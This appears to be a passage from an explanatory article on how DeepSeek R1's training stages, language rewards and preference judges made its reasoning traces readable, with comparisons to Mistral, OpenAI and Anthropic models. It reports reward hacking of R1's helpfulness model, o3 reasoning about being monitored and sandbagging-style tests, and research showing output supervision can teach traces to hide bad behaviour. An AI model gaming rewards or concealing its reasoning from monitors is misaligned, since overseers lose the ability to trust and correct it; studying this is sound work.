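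The supplement prints the prompt DeepSeek-V3 was given for writing the solution that follows the trace. The solution had to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps. For the trace itself, the supplement quotes only the instruction to translate. The people who checked the rewritten traces could confirm that they were clear and sound, but they couldn't tell by reading whether a model would reach the answer as reliably from the new version as from the old one. Even a word with little meaning, like the opening "Alright" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, can matter.

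A few thousand traces are enough to set a style, but using so few limits how much this stage could remove. The model could then recover useful strategies during the full stage of reinforcement learning that followed, provided it could express them in that style.

### A reward for keeping to one language

In stage 2, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the reward for correct answers:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

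A 1,000-word Chinese trace that includes 100 English words receives a reward of 0.9. The count treats all foreign words alike, so an exact technical term lowers the reward as much as a stray fragment. It also misses most of the other oddities. An English trace would receive the full reward even if it contained clipped shorthand, "watchers" in a private sense, or word salad made only of English words.

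The reward looks mild, since a response that is 90% in the target language loses only 0.1. But GRPO compares responses within a group and divides by the standard deviation, which can make a small difference count for a great deal. Suppose a model writes eight correct responses to a question. Four are fully in the target language and earn 1 for correctness and 1 for language, a total of 2.0. The other four are 90% in the target language and earn 1.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are

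(2.0 − 1.95) / 0.05 = +1 and (1.9 − 1.95) / 0.05 = −1

These are the same advantages that right and wrong answers receive when half the group is right and all the responses are equally consistent. If the second four responses had been 99% in the target language, their advantage would still have been −1. The table compares this group with two others, leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all the responses:

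| Group of eight responses | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct: four at 100%, four at 90% | 2.0 and 1.9 | +1 and −1 |
| All wrong: four at 100%, four at 90% | 1.0 and 0.9 | +1 and −1 |
| Four correct at 90%, four wrong at 100% | 1.9 and 1.0 | +1 and −1 |

In the third group, the correct responses get the positive advantage even though they mix languages, because correctness outweighs a small amount of mixing whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. In the other two groups, language alone determines the update. R1 learned from such groups to keep to one language, while R1-Zero had learned nothing about its reasoning from them.

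The pressure to stay in one language is therefore strongest on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. On easy questions, this probably does little harm. On very hard ones, it could make language switching rarer before the model discovers that switching sometimes leads to a solution. The training arithmetic allows this, but DeepSeek's reports contain no evidence that it happened.

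In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, language consistency stayed stable with the language-consistency reward but declined steadily over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning without it. The reward also slightly lowered accuracy on programming problems. The test is relevant to the dispute about drift, at least for language mixing, because the model had already learned from readable examples and still began to mix languages when DeepSeek rewarded only its answers.

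### Filtering and the second round of examples

DeepSeek next used the model from stage 2 to produce examples for stage 3. It sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. Because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", it also removed traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Since DeepSeek still filtered for mixed languages, the language reward had probably not eliminated language mixing.

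These rules filter traces by form, regardless of what a passage contributes. A model working on a programming problem may draft some code, step through it by hand and correct it, and the filter would discard that trace if the draft was in a code block. Problems that the model solved only in untidy traces would again disappear from the examples. If those were mostly the hardest problems, the filter removed the cases where unusual reasoning was most likely to be useful.

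Much of R1-Zero's way of working clearly survived, however, including its changes of approach and its checking. In one mathematics example in the supplement, the task is to find the whole number n for which the smallest possible value of a certain sum is also a whole number. The trace is in a chatty first-person voice and opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The model considers a geometric approach before turning to calculus. It reaches a short formula, writes that this seems too simple, and rechecks its steps. It then finds n = 12 and checks that the sum comes to 145.

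The examples were also long, averaging about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming, so DeepSeek was not demanding brevity. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole response, so R1 would have learned by-product text such as "Hmm" and "Okay" from these readable traces along with the mathematics.

About 200,000 further examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks outside reasoning. For some of these, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write a trace. It told the model to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and start by considering who the user was and what they needed, including needs they hadn't mentioned. One example is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". In the trace, the model considers an underwater setting, picks a rhyme scheme and plans the twist before writing the poem.

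The supplement calls these "artificial reasoning traces" and reports that they helped the model interpret requests. They show how DeepSeek wanted reasoning to be written, rather than how a model discovered a solution. They don't directly remove any of R1-Zero's reasoning, but the general examples made up 22% of the stage 3 data, and a model that learns one style for poems and factual questions may well use it for mathematics too.

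### Preferences come last

Language mixing returned in stage 4, particularly when the training questions came in several languages, and DeepSeek kept the language reward. It also added two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 had compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The harmlessness model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

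Only the harmlessness reward model evaluated the reasoning traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

By the time those 400 steps began, the traces had already gone through rewriting, translation, two sets of filters and a long period of reinforcement learning with a reward based on a word count. Much of the change from R1-Zero's style must therefore have happened before any learned preference reward was used. That reward also mostly wasn't applied to the traces, so a reward model's penalty on strange prose explains less of R1's readability than one might expect.

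Human preferences could still influence the reasoning traces indirectly in two ways. First, DeepSeek-V3 did much of the rewriting, and its earlier tuning on responses that people like had already shaped how it tidied reasoning. Second, GRPO credits a response as a whole, so when the helpfulness reward model scores a summary highly, training also reinforces the trace that came before it. Traces that tend to precede high-scoring summaries would become more common, even though the reward model is never shown the traces.

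The information that could be lost in this stage is harder to identify than in the earlier stages. Training with the harmlessness model could teach R1 to leave certain thoughts out of its traces, which would make the traces look better without necessarily changing what R1 does.

### DeepSeek's later models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the language-consistency reward and adds a length penalty. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. These models generated the training examples for the final model, which then went through one combined stage of reinforcement learning. For tasks without a checkable answer, another model graded responses against a list of criteria written for each prompt.

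V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. With the same rewards as before, the eight correct responses would have advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, while a group that was half right and half wrong would have +0.5 and −0.5. A small lapse in language would therefore count a tenth as much as a wrong answer, whereas the two could count equally in R1's training. The report doesn't state how heavily V3.2 weights the language reward, so the real ratio may differ.

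DeepSeek also found a way to keep language consistent that doesn't require checking which language the model is using. It used top-p sampling, in which a model picks only from its most probable tokens, for instance the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 95%. Training then ignored the tokens that sampling had excluded. A Chinese word with a probability of one in ten thousand in an English sentence would almost never appear, so training could never reinforce it. Meta's filter for gibberish works on a similar principle.

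The success of this method is a small piece of evidence about where language mixing comes from. If excluding improbable tokens helps keep the language consistent, some mixing probably starts with accidental switches that happened to appear in successful responses. The by-product explanation predicts this, though a useful switch could also start as an accident.

Neither measure targets the kind of shorthand that 1a3orn found in V3.2's traces.

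*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists trained with an adapted version of V3.2's process, so the language reward may have carried over, although the account of their training mentions length penalties and no language reward. DeepSeek replaced the combined stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a specialist. More than ten specialists acted as teachers. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum, over the teachers, of

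D = Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )

where p is the final model's probability for a token and q is the teacher's.

Unlike in GRPO, each token gets its own correction, so a stray word can be penalized even when the answer is right. The correction also penalizes the final model more for adding a habit that its teacher lacks than for dropping one that its teacher has. Suppose the final model would write an odd word with probability 0.1, while its teacher would do so with probability 0.001. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, D is about 0.37. If the two probabilities are swapped, D is only about 0.10.

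This should make the final model's traces at least as regular as those of its teachers, without anyone defining readability. It also means that training penalizes the model little for losing a strategy that a specialist uses only occasionally. It is unknown whether V4 lost any strategies this way, and DeepSeek reports that the method successfully combined the specialists' abilities.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) introduces no new training algorithms, but it explains the length penalty in detail. The user or developer sets an effort level between 1 and 100, and training subtracts more reward per reasoning token at low effort than at high effort. GRPO compares only responses written at the same level. When all the answers are right, the shorter traces score higher, an effect similar to that of the language reward. DeepSeek's published methods now include an explicit penalty on length,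 which applies equally to needless repetition and to connecting words that a reader needs.

### Mistral's simpler method

The French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium, with reinforcement learning alone, using no traces from other reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early runs without any rule about language, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral considered the mixing undesirable for users. This is independent evidence that language mixing is not limited to models from DeepSeek or other Chinese developers.

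Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. It removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then used a small program to identify the language of each. If all three were in the same language, the response earned a bonus of 0.1. A correct answer earned 0.9, and correct formatting another 0.1. Mistral also instructed the model to think and answer in the user's language.

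Mistral's bonus was all or nothing, whereas DeepSeek's reward falls a little with every foreign word. Mistral's method is more tolerant because a program that identifies a trace's main language would probably still classify a long French trace as French if it contained a few English terms. It therefore puts less pressure on the short switches that made up most of QwQ-32B-Preview's mixing, and more on traces that shift entirely into another language.

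The bonus was also small compared with the reward for correctness. Mistral subtracted each group's mean reward and rescaled over a larger batch. If every response in a group was correct and half earned the bonus, the advantages before rescaling would be +0.05 and −0.05, compared with +0.45 and −0.45 if half the responses were correct and half were wrong.

Mistral had removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, so that penalty could not keep the language steady. The bonus and the instructions were still enough to keep Magistral mostly in the user's language, even in languages outside the six, and Mistral says performance on reasoning tasks did not suffer. The method needed no rewriting of traces, so it could discard little apart from the language switches. The bonus could not detect private word senses or nonsense within one language, so the method did not address either problem.

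### Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers who don't publish their full training methods are harder to compare. Anthropic's Claude models write some of the most conventional traces, and none of the Claude models that Jose tested produced illegible text. Anthropic has disclosed that graders accidentally received the traces during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent Claude models, with no instructions on how to use them. A grader that receives a trace may give the response a lower score because the trace is confusing, even without instructions to do so.

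Schoen suspects that every Claude model has effectively had substantial training on its traces, either through leaks of this kind or because later models learned from earlier models' traces. If so, the readability of those traces shows what such training can achieve, but little about what outcome rewards do alone. nostalgebraist replies that nobody should be sure an uninstructed grader had much effect, or even in which direction. The disclosure establishes that the traces were exposed to training, but not that this exposure made them readable.

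OpenAI's models show that readability can also decline from one release to the next. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, includes measurements by Apollo Research of how many reasoning tokens were in a script other than Latin:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 (a test version) | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

The share rose about 34-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, to roughly one token in 180. Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, which suggests that a translator, or a reader who knows those languages, could follow much of the text. Apollo also found the words more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, but mixing can accompany failure without causing it. Without knowing how OpenAI's training changed between these models, we cannot tell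 whether the company added something that encouraged mixing or removed something that had limited it.

### o3, where safety training made the traces stranger

The interventions described so far all aimed to make traces readable or could plausibly have helped to do so. But later training toward human standards does not always make reasoning more readable. The strangest feature of o3's reasoning, its long runs of "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", seems to have grown during safety training, after the stage that taught the model to solve problems.

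OpenAI studied versions of o3 from before any safety training, in which words such as "watchers" had already shifted in meaning. Schoen, who examined these early traces and helped to release a few of them, reports that the repeated strings were far rarer than in the finished model. OpenAI's safety training used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's rules before it answers, and that includes supervised fine-tuning on traces. Schoen had thought the repetition came entirely from the earlier reinforcement learning, but now attributes most of it to this fine-tuning.

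The public evidence is thin because OpenAI released only a few traces, and Schoen doesn't claim that such fine-tuning always has this effect. Nobody has explained the mechanism either. Schoen says the odd vocabulary was more common on GPQA's science questions than in safety tests. This seems to count against a clash between habits from problem-solving and habits from safety training, which would be one version of 1a3orn's proposal that two learned tendencies can clash and produce garbled text. A chemistry question should rarely trigger the safety habits.

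The finding means that the most quoted examples of o3's reasoning are poor evidence about what outcome rewards do. nostalgebraist accepts this, but points out that even the early traces were harder to read than those of any other model they had worked with.

Safety training also changed what o3's traces discussed. OpenAI counted how often the model reasoned about how it might be scored or monitored, beyond what the task described. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of responses before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the reasoning fell in the first test because the model behaves well for better reasons or because it has learned to leave those thoughts out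 of its trace.

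## Why human and model judges mark down unfamiliar reasoning

Human and model judges both affected how R1 came to reason. Annotators rewrote reasoning traces, DeepSeek-V3 tidied them, and reward models scored responses in the last stage of training. Training on such judgements removes little of value if the judges mark text down because it is wrong or confusing, but it can remove approaches that work as well as the common ones if they mark text down merely because it is unusual.

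### A model of typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency to favour conventional text typicality bias. They base the idea on findings from psychology. People come to like things they have met often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper models a judge's score for a response y to a prompt x as

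r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model assigns to the response, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The reference model is usually the base model, whose probabilities reflect how typical a text is of its training data. The logarithm becomes more negative as a response becomes less probable, so if α is above zero, an unusual response scores lower than an equally useful typical one.

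Preference tuning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the model's divergence from the reference model. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. That requires

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

to have the same value for every response. Solving for π shows that the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If we put the judge's score into this expression, the bias term becomes π_ref to the power α/β, and the noise cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The result is

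π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model can solve a problem equally well with a familiar algebraic method or an unusual geometric one. The reference model chooses algebra with probability 0.9 and geometry with probability 0.1. If α equals β, γ is 2, so the weights are squared to 0.81 and 0.01. Geometry's share falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%.

| α compared with β | γ | Share of the unusual method |
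|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 10% |
| Half | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| Equal | 2 | 1.2% |
| Double | 3 | 0.14% |

To keep its original 10% share, the geometric method would have to be better than the algebraic one by about 2.2α in real usefulness. Its fall to 1.2% also gives later reinforcement learning far fewer chances to reinforce it. In a group of 16 responses, a method with a 10% share appears at least once about 81% of the time, and one with a 1.2% share about 18% of the time.

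The formula uses π_ref both for the penalty and for the judge's sense of what is typical. R1-Zero's habits don't fit this, because reinforcement learning had made them common in the model's writing while they remained strange to readers. The same algebra still works if we replace π_ref in the bias term with the judge's own probabilities. Suppose the model uses an odd style half the time, and the judge assigns probability 0.1 to that style and 0.9 to the ordinary one. If α equals β, the odd style falls from 50% of outputs to 10%.

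### How large the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how well the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which response people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than the other response in its pair to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

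When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

However, when two responses are equally correct, the one a base model finds more probable may also be more helpful, because base models give high probability to fluent, well-organised prose. The estimates therefore probably reflect both a bias and raters' reasonable preference for clarity. HelpSteer also consists of ordinary responses, so it can't show how people would rate a correct solution written half in Chinese.

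We can't take γ directly from the estimates either, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole response, while the estimates use the average per token. For a 500-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.0011 on the total. If we ignore how GRPO rescales rewards, γ would be about 2.1 with R1-Zero's β of 0.001, but only 1.03 with the β of 0.04 in the original GRPO experiments. The formula also describes the end point of training run to completion, whereas R1's preference rewards lasted 400 steps. There is good evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but how much narrowing this causes is uncertain.

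Later training doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make outputs either less or more varied than the training examples, depending on the model and the data. But the paper links preference tuning to a loss of variety, and notes that collecting more preference data doesn't fix this, because a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

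The narrowing may also hide responses without erasing them. In its main experiments, *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for several responses with their probabilities, instead of one at a time. When R1 wrote stories this way, its diversity score rose from 24.8 to 49.0, while its quality score fell from 63.0 to 58.2. So R1 could still write many stories that it rarely produced when asked for one. But stories have no single right ending, and a rare method of proof may be harder to recover.

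### Human ratings of reasoning traces

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how people rated different kinds of reasoning trace with how much each kind helped as training material. The task was to answer questions about overlapping events, such as using a dated list of a man's jobs to find who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

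Each of 100 participants rated five examples of one of four kinds of trace on a scale from 1 to 5. The four kinds were R1's traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and very short traces from a program. The program's traces named the relation between the two events and quoted the relevant fact.

| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
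|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped explain the model's answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Participants found R1's traces the hardest to follow and the most tiring. But when Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of trace, R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four. The program's traces, which people liked best, gave the lowest accuracy of the four kinds. In the longer version of the study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, the two smallest models were less accurate with the program's traces than with no traces (52.9% versus 60.3% for a Qwen model, and 39.6% versus 44.7% for a Llama model).

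A developer who rewarded traces according to these ratings would therefore have favoured the kind of trace that taught the models least. The study doesn't show that people undervalue strange reasoning, though. R1's traces had already been through DeepSeek's readability stages, so the low ratings probably reflect length and digressions rather than mixed languages or words used with private meanings. Length could also explain why the traces were useful for training, since a two-sentence trace leaves a model little space for reasoning.

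The questions were also so simple that a reader needed only one fact. A long trace is bound to be tiresome on such questions, but might be welcome on a hard problem. Some of the statistics are also puzzling. The researchers found no significant difference in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries, although the ratings were 4.65 and 2.87. The overall pattern is clear enough, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

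### What model judges reward

Developers usually make a reward model by adapting a language model, and some of the language model's tendencies seem to carry over. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined the scores that ten reward models gave to individual words. On a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common English words. Eight did so for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are generally more common, so the researchers also controlled for sentiment. The paper compares the pattern to the mere-exposure effect and suggests that it comes from the base model.

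A similar bias appears with longer responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of the preference data they were trained on. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference tuning worked better when the reward model and the model being trained shared a base model, and suggests that a shared style may be part of the reason.

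A reward model's score can also depend heavily on how well a solution flows and very little on the problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and Wang (2025) found that deleting the problem statement hardly changed scores, whereas changing the numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning affected them much more. Such a model could therefore mark down a correct trace that skips steps or jumps between approaches, and it might take few points off a smooth solution to the wrong problem.

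False starts are a particular risk because reasoning models make so many of them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that gave almost no credit to some correct proofs, including R1's answer to an olympiad problem, because the model had first tried something that failed. Human graders marked only the final argument. In one comparison, 80% of the 20 largest disagreements between the grader and humans involved polished proofs with basic logical errors. Giving the grader a reference solution helped it distinguish fluent writing from correct mathematics.

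The most relevant evidence on language mixing is that model judges lean towards English over Chinese. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had them choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one, sometimes in different languages. It tested whether they preferred English because they found it more probable, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Judges may therefore mark down Chinese for reasons beyond unfamiliarity. Each answer was in one language, so the result applies to reasoning that mixes languages only by analogy.

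Researchers have also studied whether models favour their own writing. A judge that scores its own answers highly might be biased, or its answers might be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separated these possibilities by comparing each judge's scores with more trustworthy judgements of the same answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains the bias. Among the responses to which each judge assigned the highest probability, the measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity may account for most of the bias on health questions, but something else contributed to it on programming problems, where judges were much more lenient with answers they recognised as their own.

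*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family, or models that behaved like them. This bias is relevant to R1 because DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences for R1's helpfulness reward model.

### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, besides repeating each comparison, DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 when it collected those preferences, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. Dropping near-ties should weaken typicality bias somewhat, since the bias matters most when responses are similar in quality. None of these steps measured or controlled for how typical the responses were.

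The instructions to the judge could have strengthened the bias. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, had to write its own answer first and then compare both responses with it. That helps a judge catch factual mistakes, but it also makes the judge's own approach the standard, so a valid answer that took a different approach would look like a departure. The judge also had to consider creativity and novelty "when needed", which could have reduced the bias.

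The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes a chart of the resulting reward model failing. Over about 700 training steps, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The chart's axis for the share of problems solved in one attempt runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was probably no more than about 8 percentage points. That would still be a large fall for a model that solved about a third of the problems.

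DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, and explains that systematic biases in a reward model can damage complex reasoning in this way.

The case is good evidence that preference training can damage problem-solving while the measured reward improves. It is weaker evidence for typicality bias, because DeepSeek does not identify the biases its model exploited. The reward model could have overrated certain phrases or layouts. It had also learned only from questions that didn't require reasoning, so its scores for anything like a programming solution may have been unreliable. And long training on general questions could make a model worse at programming even with a perfect reward, if it got too little programming practice.

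The released R1 had some protection because DeepSeek continued to train it on reasoning problems with automatic checks during its 400 steps with preference rewards. A correct solution to one of those problems earned its accuracy reward no matter how unusual the method was.

### When marking down is justified

Unfamiliar text is often wrong. Most garbled reasoning comes from a model that has lost track of the problem, and Meta found that gibberish usually lowered the reward early in training. The faulty copy of R1 that nostalgebraist identified also got more answers wrong, so a judge would usually have been right to mark down its strange traces.

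A judge who can't check an argument has to rely on signs such as how familiar it looks. Suppose that 70 out of 100 familiar-looking proofs are correct, but only 30 out of 100 strange ones. A judge who can't follow the strange proofs will be right most often by always preferring the familiar proof when comparing one of each. Training on those preferences then also pushes against the 30 strange proofs that were correct, all of which an automatic check would have rewarded. The judge's guess is reasonable, and the loss comes from using it as a reward.

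When readers can't check the answer, as with an essay, a diagnosis or a plan, they have only the text to go on and can't give credit for reasoning it fails to convey. Even where answers can be checked, the reasoning may not deserve credit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that models trained on outcome rewards do not always rely on their written steps to reach an answer. Adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and is sufficient to reach it gave the same accuracy as outcome rewards alone. Judges who mark down a trace they can't follow may therefore be marking down text that had little effect on the answer.

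Many preference rewards don't score the reasoning trace. R1's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so a Chinese phrase or a false start in the reasoning could not have lowered the helpfulness score.

### How pressure on answers reaches the trace

A reward that depends only on a model's answer can still change its reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows this for safety training. A monitor penalised bad behaviour in the model's answers and had no access to its reasoning, yet the traces came to hide bad behaviour. The paper identifies two mechanisms.

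Training a model's answers may also change its reasoning traces through generalisation, because the same network writes both. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may begin to write safe-looking traces too. Similarly, a model that learns to give users plain, conventional summaries could begin to reason in plain, conventional prose.

The other mechanism is selection, in which training reinforces the traces that tend to precede high-scoring answers. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, four with ordinary traces and four with strange ones. A judge who reads only the summaries gives 1 to a conventional summary and 0 to an odd one. All four ordinary traces lead to conventional summaries, but only two of the strange ones do. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives each response with a conventional summary an advantage of about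 +0.58 and each response with an odd one about −1.73. The advantages sum to about +2.3 for the ordinary traces and −2.3 for the strange ones, so training makes strange traces less common even though the judge never reads them.

Selection can change the style of the traces only if it is connected to the style of the answers. If all eight summaries had been equally conventional, the rewards would have been equal and the traces would not have changed. Jose found that models return to clear prose for their answers even after illegible traces, which suggests that the connection is often weak. Generalisation doesn't need this connection, but nobody has measured how far a preference for conventional answers spreads to reasoning. The safety experiments show that this kind of generalisation can happen, but they don't show that it made R1 more readable.

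Rewarding answers that a judge prefers can also teach a model to leave things out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) examined cases where a hint in the question had changed a model's answer. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, scored responses that didn't mention the hint above those that acknowledged it in well over half of the comparisons. This preference is understandable, because admitting that a hint decided the answer reads oddly and makes the response less convincing. If the model learned to leave such admissions out of its reasoning traces too, the traces would read more smoothly but reveal less about how it reached its answer.

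## What the readability stages cost in accuracy

Pressure to reason in conventional text doesn't necessarily make a model worse at solving problems. DeepSeek published one comparison of training with and without this pressure, which people often cite as proof that making reasoning readable reduces accuracy.

### DeepSeek's test of the language reward

DeepSeek ran an ablation, training the same model with and without the language-consistency reward to measure its effect. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to imitate R1, and each run lasted about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* presents the results in three charts.

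Language consistency declined only in the run without the reward. The chart's axis goes no lower than 0.86, so at least 86% of the words in that run must have stayed in the target language. Accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was comparable in the two runs. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the run with the reward did slightly worse. The supplement gives no figure for the gap, but it can be no more than 12 percentage points, the full range of the axis.

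The charts show a single run of each kind, and two runs of reinforcement learning can differ slightly by chance. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight degradation in "the model's performance", meaning the model in the test rather than R1. R1 is nearly a hundred times as large, and DeepSeek hasn't published a version of it trained without the reward.

R1 could have lost less accuracy than the distilled model, because a bigger model may reason almost equally well in Chinese and English. But it could also have lost more, because the distilled model had learned from R1's readable traces and had few odd habits to lose. The test therefore measured how much accuracy a readable model loses when it is kept to one language, not how much is lost by rewriting R1-Zero's traces or filtering out untidy ones.

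The supplement doesn't explain why accuracy fell in programming but not in mathematics. One possibility is that programming traces are full of English names for functions and variables. If the reward counted those names as English words, a model reasoning in Chinese about a program would lose reward for using them.

### R1-Zero compared with R1

DeepSeek also published scores for R1-Zero and for each of the four stages of R1's training. The table includes CNMO, a Chinese olympiad for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions that Jose used. The Codeforces figure is the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

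| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1: rewritten examples | Stage 2: reinforcement learning | Stage 3: filtered examples | Stage 4: final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

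R1 is much better than R1-Zero at programming and about equal on AIME, where its lead of 1.9 points is less than one problem out of 30. It is worse on GPQA by 4.3 points, or eight or nine questions out of 198, and on CNMO by 9.3 points. The GPQA and CNMO results are some evidence that the readability stages reduced accuracy, but the Codeforces result is evidence against it.

Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the readability stages, because too much else differed between the two models. R1 learned from about 800,000 examples that R1-Zero never had, and some of its gains in programming probably come from those. *DeepSeek-R1* credits general text and software engineering data with raising the score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, from 25.6% to 44.8% in stage 3.

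R1's shorter training could also explain why it did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA and CNMO. R1-Zero trained for about two and a half times as long on the same number of chips. Its accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek doubled its response limit late in training, whereas R1's first round of reinforcement learning kept the original limit. R1's scores on both tests rose at every stage, although slowly by the end, so it might have caught up with more training.

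The largest fall in the table is between R1-Zero and stage 1, where the AIME score is 18.9 points lower and the CNMO score 30.1 points lower. The stage 1 model started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and never had R1-Zero's abilities, so these differences don't measure the damage done by rewriting R1-Zero's traces. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME when its training began, so a few thousand rewritten examples were enough to bring a model from a similar starting point most of the way to R1-Zero's level. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples, which is plausible. Unedited traces might have taught the model more, but DeepSeek reports no test of this.

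### A decline within one model

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a similar table for a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Here each stage continued training the same model, so a lower score means the model got worse at the task. The first column gives scores after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Alibaba then taught the model to answer either with or without a reasoning trace, and finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks.

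| Test | After reasoning training | After learning both modes | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
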